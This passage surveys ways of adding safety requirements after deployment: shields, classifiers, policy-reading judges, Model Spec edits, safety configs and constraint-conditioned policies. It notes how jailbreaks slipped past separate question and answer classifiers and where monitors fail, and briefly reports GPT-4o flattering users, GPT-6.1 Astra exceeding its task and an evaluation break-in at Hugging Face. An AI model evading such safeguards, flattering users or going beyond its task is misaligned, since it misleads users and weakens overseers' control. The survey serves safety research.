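A shield is a runtime monitor that replaces or forbids actions which would break a formally stated constraint. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how a constraint determines the permitted actions of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. Every T seconds at most, the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. It may always brake. At position x and speed v, it may accelerate only if

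$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating for one cycle and the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T one second, they add up to 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres. If at least that much track lies ahead, the shield allows whatever action the learned controller selects; otherwise it overrides any command to accelerate.

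If the railway moves the stopping point, only e changes, and nobody has to retrain the controller. But this train needs 200 metres to stop even if it brakes at once, so no shield can enforce a new stopping point 150 metres ahead. A late requirement can arrive when the system has no safe action left, and several constraints can together forbid every action.

The formula also depends on the braking rate, B. If wet rails halve B, the train needs 461.5 metres before it may accelerate. Feng and colleagues' shield can start with cautious bounds on how the train responds to its controls, measure its actual acceleration as it runs, and permit more actions as the bounds tighten. Experts still have to decide beforehand which quantities are uncertain and what form the constraint takes.

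#### A new shield around an old network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, automated much of this work for neural networks that somebody has already trained. Their method has three steps:

1. Search for a simple program that imitates the network but stays safe. For a pendulum that a motor holds upright, one such program just multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, and adds the results.
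2. Find a region of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and has no way out while the program is in control. A solver proves these properties from the equations of motion.
3. In use, predict where the network's next action would lead. If that state is inside the region, allow the action. If not, use the program's action instead.

The program could control the system alone, but usually less well. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the system took about 1,913 steps to settle under the program alone, compared with 681 under the network and shield together.

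Zhu and colleagues then tightened the requirement, lowering the pendulum's limit from 90 degrees from upright to 30 and cutting its permitted angular velocity similarly. The old network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs. A new shield prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions.

They also changed the surroundings of several larger networks, each of which had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train:

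| Change | Failures in 1,000 runs without a shield | Time to build the new shield | Decisions overridden, out of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer pole on the cart | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Heavier pendulum | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Longer pendulum | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| New obstacle in a car's path | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The first three changes made a domain assumption false, while the obstacle added a requirement. In each case, building a shield took well under half as long as training a network. The shields added 3–8% to the running time, so they were far quicker than the safety controller in Zhou and colleagues' driving test. But the car's shield overrode about 2% of decisions, and a network that needs so many corrections may be worth repairing once the shield has made it safe to use.

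The proof holds only if the equations describe the real system. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks a related assumption, that a function in a learned safety certificate does not rise on average while the system runs. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1, raises it when the function rises, lowers it when the function falls, and sounds an alarm if the score reaches 1/α. If α is 5%, the alarm sounds at a score of 20, and a valid certificate causes a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. A true alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the system, which may happen long before an accident or without one.

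### AnySafe: a constraint given as a picture

Some unwanted outcomes are easier to show than to write as a formula. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. The user supplies an image of what must not happen, such as the objects lying in one area. Later, the user can forbid a different area and have the robot collect objects in the first one.

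The robot uses a learned world model to predict the result of each action from camera images. AnySafe converts the user's image of a forbidden scene into the same numerical form as these predictions and measures their similarity. It then estimates how close the robot's surroundings would come to the forbidden scene even if the robot took the best actions available to avoid it. If the next action would bring them too close, AnySafe substitutes its own action. It can accept a new image without retraining because it was trained with every image in the world model's data as a possible constraint.

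Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for "too close" on pairs of images that people would regard as the same failure. For the robot arm, they chose a threshold at which the similarity measure would recognise at least 90% of such pairs. This guarantee doesn't cover the whole filter, because the estimate of what will happen next can also be wrong.

In a simulation, a car started from 250 positions from which it could have stayed safe. AnySafe's steering kept it safe 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for an image-based filter built for a single constraint and 98.8% for an adjustable filter that received the car's true position. Working from images therefore made the car less safe in this test, while accepting new constraints had little or no such effect. With the real arm, objects came too close to the forbidden area less than 2% of the time.

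AnySafe can adapt only to the kinds of images it was trained on. A user can forbid a new part of the table because the training images showed objects all over it, but can't forbid spilled coffee if no training image showed any. The user can therefore add a requirement after deployment only if the developer anticipated that kind of outcome.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Conversations can't be described by equations of motion, so chatbot developers use classifiers, which are models that label text as acceptable or not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic turns written rules into training data for these models. The rules allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic calls the rules a constitution, but they are a content policy, separate from its account of how Claude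 should behave.

Anthropic uses the rules to generate many artificial examples of permitted and forbidden text. It adds variations and a pool of harmless material, then trains one classifier to check what users write and another to check Claude's answer as Claude produces it. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

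According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the two classifiers, which judged questions and answers separately, by making a question and its answer each look harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a single classifier that judges an answer together with its question. The new classifier improved security but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

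In the final version, a probe screens every exchange using a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determined whether to block the exchange. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required. The table compares it with earlier designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

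| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Queries refused in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

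Cost clearly fell, but the evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would have found one or none by chance more than 10% of the time. No tester found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. Testers in the official programme found none against the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

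Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of that fall probably came from something other than the new architecture, such as where they set the thresholds.

In mid-2026, somebody reported a jailbreak technique for Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique.

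### Classifiers that read the rule

A classifier trained on examples has to infer the rule from them, so every change to the rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. To add a requirement, a developer only has to edit the policy.

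OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several written policies at once, and a result counted as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based both models, scored 52.2%, and GPT-5's reasoning model scored 43.2%.

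A model can get these scores while applying most individual rules correctly. For example, a model that applied each of five written policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public sets of labelled messages, both models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This suggests that a developer meeting a late requirement could start with a model that reads the rule, because nobody has thousands of labelled examples on the first day. Once reviewers have labelled enough real cases, the developer could train a cheaper and more accurate classifier.

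Reading and reasoning about rules takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user carries on, which avoids a delay, but the user may read something harmful before OpenAI can intervene.

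When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use. Strict early rules give some protection against hazards nobody has described yet, but they can also block harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic also relaxed its rules after release, cutting the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

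### Patch locality

Malomgré and Simoens use "patch locality" to mean that developers can deal with many newly observed failures through small updates to the judge and its audit records, without retraining or withdrawing the generator. Each update has a version number, a signature and evidence that it has not broken anything that worked before, so the developer can release it gradually and withdraw it if it causes trouble.

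Their first demonstration repaired a learned judge that scored positions in a three-dimensional space. On a grid of 8,000 points, the judge wrongly credited 4,927 and rightly credited 783. After 12 rounds of patches, it credited none of the 4,927 and still credited all 783. A simpler method with fixed-width patches had not finished after 25 rounds.

The demonstration had no generator, so it shows that patches can correct a judge but not that a complete system then behaves safely. Malomgré and Simoens also looked for errors and measured success on the same grid, so they did not test the space between grid points. Each patch was local, but together the patches changed the judge's verdict on more than 60% of the grid.

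The second demonstration used 15 fixed cases from an imaginary patient portal. At first the system allowed six replies and sent nine for review. After two updates, with the same generator, it allowed nine, blocked six and sent none for review. The updates resolved cases the developers already had, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle new ones. The judge was a set of simple hand-written checks, and Malomgré and Simoens say they were testing the update process rather than the medical advice. They did not measure how much human review would cost or how attackers would adapt.

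### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms outnumbered real ones in the earlier example of a detector for psychosis and mania, and the problem is worse for rarer harms. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. A million conversations include 100 harmful ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

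$$\frac{95}{95 + 5000} \approx 1.9\%$$

or about 2%. If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, it turns away 5,000 innocent users to stop 95 harmful conversations. That may be worthwhile for help with a chemical weapon but not for a rude joke. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm instead, they need about 425 hours.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more harmful conversations. Flagging all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. A second check that confirmed 95% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones would leave about 90 real and 100 false alarms, so nearly half would be real.

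That calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A second classifier similar to the first would tend to repeat the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and classifier agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked well together.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another cheap first check, in which Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. A million harmless conversations would still produce 10,000 false alarms, so Claude also gives each case a priority score for human reviewers. Because the figures measure agreement with another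 classifier, they don't show how often both missed the same harm. But Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified, so a monitor can also help a developer discover late requirements.

### What a monitor cannot observe

The main limit of every monitor is that it cannot enforce a requirement that depends on information it does not receive. If two situations produce the same input, the monitor has no basis for treating them differently. Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, 999 of them to avoid an accident and one to cause harm. A monitor that receives only the question has to either refuse the 999 harmless people or help the dangerous one, however accurate its classifier is.

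Developers can sometimes solve this by giving the monitor more information, as Anthropic did when it combined questions and answers. An account's history might also distinguish some of the 1,000 people, though using it would reduce their privacy. But no monitor inside a chatbot can check what a user does after closing the window.

Developers therefore often have to enforce a substitute. The requirement "Lead no user deeper into a delusion" concerns a person's beliefs over weeks, while a monitor might check only whether each reply endorses an ungrounded belief. Enforcing the check satisfies the requirement only under the domain assumption that replies which pass don't feed delusions. The aircraft that overshot the wet runway had the same problem, because its software could detect the wheels turning but not the plane moving.

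Blocking is also not enough when a requirement calls for something good to happen. A filter can stop a careless reply to someone in crisis, but that person still needs an answer. Zhu and colleagues' shield falls back on a safe program, and a chatbot needs an equivalent, such as a prepared message or another model that handles these conversations better.

### How monitors compare with retraining

On the five yardsticks, a monitor's clearest advantage is how quickly it can take effect. OpenAI says it can change Safety Reasoner's rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, and Zhu and colleagues built their shields for changed surroundings in under ten minutes. Neither claim includes the time people need to write a good rule or a correct set of equations. Fast updates also don't guarantee that safeguards keep pace with new models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release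 of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

A monitor checks everything that passes through it, which can include traffic from older models that the developer no longer retrains. A probe is harder to reuse on other models than a separate classifier because it depends on the internal numbers of one particular model. Neither helps if nobody has switched it on, as happened in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

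Regressions are easier to find after adding a monitor than after retraining. The model's weights stay the same, so the monitor does damage mainly by causing delays and by blocking or replacing harmless actions, which the developer can log and count.

Monitors vary widely in how strong a guarantee they offer. A shield can come with a proof, but the proof holds only if the shield's model of its surroundings is right. The evidence for a classifier is the number of attacks that failed during testing, and attackers can keep trying after testing ends.

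Reversing a change is usually simple, because the developer can restore the previous rule or classifier without modifying the model. The developer should first check which harmful cases only the newer version blocked.

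## Editing the written constitution

A developer can rewrite its constitution in an afternoon, but users see no change until the developer applies the new text to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for people, not for the model. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so the published text can include a new rule that deployed models still break.

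### Routes from the text to the model

The fastest way for a developer to add a rule is to put it in the prompt, the text that accompanies every conversation. The rule then applies from the next conversation on, as with the overnight edit to GPT-4o's instructions. OpenAI also changed the prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A rule in the prompt works only as well as training has taught the model to obey its prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and nothing can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from companies that build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. A model that has learned this order should follow a rule in a system message even when a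 user asks it not to.

A slower method is to use the text to make or grade training data. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns the safety rules themselves and practises reasoning about them before it answers, so the prompt need not include them later. With either method, the model has learned from the old text, so an edit requires more training. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of Constitutional AI in *Controllable Safety Alignment*.

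A developer can also give the text to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. If the reward model receives the rules along with each answer, the developer can change the rules without retraining the reward model. The chatbot still has to be trained with the new scores.

Training may also fail to transfer the text faithfully. According to OpenAI, training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to bad behaviour in other situations. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete.

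### Safety configs

Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the speed of prompting with the reliability of training. They trained a model once, to obey any "safety config", a policy written in ordinary language at the start of its prompt. For example, a config for a game company allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The company's safety experts can propose a new config, which the model's provider reviews before use. Ordinary users can't change the config.

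To make the training data, Zhang and colleagues sorted risky content into eight categories. A config could allow any of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of these categories, and ten templates turned the combinations into 2,560 differently worded configs. The researchers then generated several answers to each question, giving a small penalty for permitted risky content, a medium one for failing to address the question, and a large one for forbidden content. Training on 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers taught the model to use risky content that a config permitted, but to refuse if it could only answer by breaking a rule.

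They measured success with a score that combines helpfulness, h, which runs from 0 to 1, with obedience to the config, f, which is +1 or −1. For N configs with M questions each,

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{ij}\,f_{ij}$$

The formula in the paper divides only by N, but the reported scores are clearly averages per question. A refusal scores zero, a helpful answer within the rules adds to the score, and a helpful answer that breaks them subtracts from it.

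The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. The new configs covered weapons, drugs and sexual content, which Zhang and colleagues had left out of training.

| Set-up | Score | Helpful, within the rules | Helpful, against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar configs, with five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Familiar configs, after training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
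| New configs, with five examples in the prompt | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| New configs, after training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the score, including on new configs, so the model had learned something more general than a list of rules. But most of the gain came from helpfulness, and forbidden answers became more common. On new configs, the share of good answers rose by 22.6 percentage points and the share of forbidden ones by 5.0. The untrained model would therefore be better for a developer who considers a forbidden answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as a good answer is good. Many requirements discovered after deployment concern harms at least that serious.

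Just writing the rules into the prompt also worked poorly. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when Zhang and colleagues gave it the configs, and to 0.222 when they added five examples. They believe OpenAI had trained this model to rank instructions by authority. If so, that training did not enable it to follow a complicated instruction.

Human judges assessed a smaller set of 200 questions under five realistic configs. The trained model gave helpful answers that followed the rules 77% of the time and helpful answers that broke them 8% of the time. For a Llama model with less safety training, given the config and five examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. The trained model therefore broke the rules less often than this permissive model, but more often than a cautious one.

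The original model had also probably learned about the dangers of weapons and drugs before this training, so they are an easy test of adapting to something new. The trained model produced forbidden content most often in the category "Other Harms", which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its mixture of rare and distinct risks. A hazard that nobody thought of before release is likely to fall into that category.

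### A reward model that reads the rules

Later researchers used separate models to judge conversations against rules that can be changed. DynaGuard, for example, applies rules that its user writes, much as gpt-oss-safeguard does. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judges are poorly suited to training chatbots. Their scores tend to be either close to 0 or 1 or nearly the same for everything, so they give a chatbot little guidance on which of two flawed answers is worse.

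Jiang and colleagues' own system, CSRM, reads a conversation, its last answer and a config, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. To make the score depend on the config, they had another model write two rules for each real conversation, one that would forbid the answer and one that would permit it. They added and removed rules at random, so the correct verdict on the same answer kept changing.

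They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. They kept a pair only if a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the stricter version would catch more than 95% of what the lenient one caught. If s is the logarithm of the odds that CSRM gives to "safe", training on such a pair should minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{lenient}} - s_{\text{strict}} - m\big)$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is the margin by which an answer should look safer under the lenient rule. The paper has the two s terms in the opposite order, which would teach the model that stricter rules make an answer safer.

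The table gives each judge's F1 scores. WildGuardMix uses conventional safety rules, while the other two sets test unusual ones. CoSApien here consists of answers to Zhang and colleagues' 200 questions.

| Judge | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on a fixed list of rules | 95.0% | 84.0% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 95.3% | 85.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 91.2% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
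| CSRM trained without the invented rules | 95.3% | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| CSRM | 95.3% | 94.6% | 75.8% |

A judge with fixed rules can fail badly when the rules change, as Llama Guard's scores show. The invented rules made CSRM much better on CoSApien, but on DynaBench, which has 543 examples, CSRM beat an ordinary small language model by only 2.4 points.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small chatbot, Mistral 7B, to follow each of the five CoSApien configs, using CSRM's safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. With reinforcement learning, CSRM produced the chatbot with the best combined score under every config, but using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge always produced a safer one. For a language-learning service, the chatbot trained with CSRM scored 0.825 for safety and 4.7 for helpfulness, while the one trained with Llama scored 0.931 and 3.0.

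Multiplying the two scores lets helpfulness make up for lost safety. An answer that scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness earns 0.54, while one that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness earns only 0.45. A developer who discovers a serious safety requirement after deployment would want to give safety more weight. Jiang and colleagues tried different weights for one configuration, and CSRM offered a better trade-off than the other judges at every weight they tried. They did not study whether a chatbot could learn to exploit the reward by obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

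### One amendment, from incident to behaviour

The Model Spec's rule on delusions began with reports in 2025 of users losing touch with reality. Landymore reports in *Delusional Thinking* that OpenAI gave the press the same reply for over a month before it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

OpenAI released the retrained model on 3 October 2025 and published the amended Spec on 27 October, though it may have drafted the changes earlier. The new text extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a root-level section on respecting users' real-world ties.

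The amendment includes examples as well as rules. In one, a user believes newscasters can read his thoughts. The assistant should respond kindly and ask whether the broadcast has ever not matched what he was thinking. Agreeing with him would break the rule. If he adds that the situation is stressing him, the same question becomes a minor failure because it ignores his distress. The assistant should then suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and mention emergency help in case he feels unsafe.

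OpenAI's figures show that behaviour improved. This is evidence that the retraining and the detailed internal guides behind it worked, but not that the public text did, because that text did not yet exist when the new model came out. The text also did not prevent a later rise in responses that encourage emotional reliance, which came after OpenAI had added the rule on real-world ties.

With the published rule, an outsider who sees a chatbot encourage a delusion can still tell whether OpenAI considers that a fault. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a small set of test examples that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models comply better, although OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

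### Five values in place of many rules

By October 2026, OpenAI was relying more openly on the model's judgment. It reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats the first value as the foundation and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. The Model Spec still ranks instructions by authority.

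OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new text also warns against too much judgment, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. The model can point out that a user may later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

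Mowshowitz considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar in practice to the old one, and still a set of principles and rules for action. Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead emphasises character and virtue. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current OpenAI models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and the company is exploring new training methods to change that.

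### Can a good principle replace new rules?

If a model had the right values, a developer might never need another late requirement. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good general principle covers cases that nobody foresaw.
2. A capable model applies the principle correctly to those cases.
3. Therefore nobody needs to write a new rule when such a case appears.

The first premise is true in that "minimise harm" applies to almost everything. But a principle can apply to a case without settling it, especially when another principle applies too. One example in the 2025 Model Spec concerns a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Respect for the user's choices favours finding the flight, and concern for the user's health favours suggesting rest first. OpenAI chose suggesting rest, which a reader learns from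 the example rather than from either principle.

Such conflicts are easy to find in published constitutions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The study found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the problems appeared even among models trained on the same text, so differences between companies' texts can't fully explain the disagreement. It adds that annotators and training algorithms then have to settle the conflicts themselves. They may do so without recording their reasons.

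The scenarios were built to be difficult, so they can't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. But developers can find gaps before release by running several models on invented dilemmas like these and clarifying the text where the answers diverge. If such a test would have revealed a gap, the rule that later fills it could have been written before release. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing these documents, so most developers have little help with this work.

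There is some evidence for the second premise. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. OpenAI says newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, and in August 2026 it removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering. But mathematics has right answers, so a more capable model can discover what works. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another. It also points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

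A model may also understand a principle but not follow it. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. GPT-6.1 Astra, a far more capable model, was too willing to go beyond its task.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for every late requirement. A model, however careful or intelligent, could not derive the three-hour interval in New York's law on companion chatbots from "act with care". People also need rules that they can dispute. OpenAI observes that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

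One root-level rule added in the new Model Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Another forbids getting around a restriction by delegating the work. Both apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not it prompted them. "Minimise harm" arguably covered that attack already, but OpenAI still saw a reason to spell the rules out.

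The argument for principles is more convincing when applied to the period before anyone has written a rule. A model that cares about a user's welfare may handle the first conversation involving delusions tolerably well, months before its developer writes anything about them. The developer still needs the specific rule to test the next model and to settle cases on which reasonable people differ. The choice of examples therefore matters, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

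### How editing compares with retraining and monitoring

An edit takes effect within hours if it goes into the prompt, but may take months if it requires training. A model trained to obey configs could shorten the second delay, but only if the developer trained it that way before the late requirement appeared.

How widely an edit applies also depends on how it is made. A rule in ChatGPT's prompt doesn't affect a company that uses the same model with a different prompt, or someone running downloaded weights. A rule added through training applies as widely as any other retraining.

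Adding text can cause regressions by creating conflicts between rules. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, any of which might conflict in some situation, and a fifty-first rule adds 50 more pairs. The damage to other abilities can be small, however. Zhang and colleagues' training lowered the average on four tests of general ability by only 0.9 points out of 100.

Editing a written constitution gives a weaker guarantee than a shield does, because no proof connects the text to the model's behaviour. In the test with human judges, 8% of answers were helpful but broke the rules, even though the model had been trained specifically to obey such rules. For a severe harm, a developer would also want a runtime monitor.

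Restoring a constitution's old wording may not restore the model's old behaviour. Jiang and colleagues tested this with their reward model, CSRM, on answers that broke a single rule. CSRM flagged 84.3% of the answers when the rule was in the config, 71.8% after the rule was deleted, and 13.5% when the config explicitly permitted the conduct. They interpret the continued flagging after deletion as a bias towards common safety norms that remains from training. A developer who wants to withdraw a mistaken rule may therefore have to write that the conduct is now allowed, then test whether the model's behaviour has changed.

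## Reusing and combining existing policies

A developer may have already trained a system to meet each part of a requirement that emerges after deployment, but not all the parts at once. Suppose a hospital robot has one policy for crossing the building without touching wet floors and another for crossing it without passing close to patients. If the hospital later wants both, composing the two policies would let the developer produce the new behaviour without more training. Ten separate constraints can be combined in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways, so training for every combination in advance is rarely practical.

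### One learned policy with an adjustable limit

In the simplest case, only a numerical limit in the requirement changes. A developer can prepare for this by making the limit an input to the learned policy, along with what the robot senses. When the limit changes, the developer updates that input.

In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this with simulated robots. The robots earned reward for running or circling, and incurred a cost when they left a safe area or, in the running tasks, went too fast. They gathered training data under only three limits on the total cost of a run (20, 40 and 60). Yao and colleagues then tested them under 13 limits from 10 to 70.

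Their method, CCPO, first learns to estimate the future reward and cost of each action under any limit ε. It writes each estimate as a product,

$$Q(s,a\mid\varepsilon) = \psi(s,a)\cdot z(\varepsilon)$$

where ψ describes the situation and the action, and z depends only on the limit. If z changes smoothly, the method can fill in the values for a limit of 30 from what it learned at 20 and 40. It then multiplies the probability of each action by

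$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r - \lambda Q_c}{\eta}\right)$$

and rescales, where Q with subscript r is the expected reward, Q with subscript c is the expected cost, λ is a price on cost that rises as the limit tightens, and η controls how sharply the probabilities change. Suppose a fast action has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, a slow one has a reward of 2 and no cost, and η is 1. At a price of 0.2, the fast action becomes about 1.8 times as probable as the slow one, if they started equal. At a price of 1, the slow action becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the fast one. The learned policy trains on these adjusted probabilities for many limits, so it needs no retraining when somebody picks a new one.

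The table shows how far each method exceeded the limit, averaged over all 13 limits. One alternative feeds the limit into a standard algorithm as an extra input. The other trains a separate policy for each of the three limits and takes a weighted mix of the nearest two. For a limit of 30, it weights the policies for 20 and 40 equally.

| Simulated task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | Mix of two learned policies |
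|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Car, circling | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circling | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, running | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

CCPO was the safest in four of the five tasks. Mixing worked very well for the four-legged robot but very poorly for the running drone, and a developer could hardly have predicted this difference from the method alone. Training twice as many single-limit policies reduced the running drone's excess only to 30.2 and increased the car's.

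A developer can also build such a dial from recordings of past runs, without letting a robot practise. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on such recordings to predict the next action from recent events, the reward still wanted and the cost still allowed. If the allowed cost is 10 and the robot incurs a cost of 1, the model receives 9 as the allowed cost for the next step.

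The two targets can conflict, because a user may ask for more reward than any recorded run achieved at that cost. Liu and colleagues copied the best runs within each cost limit, labelled the copies with impossible requests, and added them to the training data. This taught the model to stay within the limit even if it missed the reward target. With a limit of 10, the model's average cost was between 45% and 88% of the limit in all five tasks. Without the relabelled copies, it exceeded the limit in every task, by 35% to 89%.

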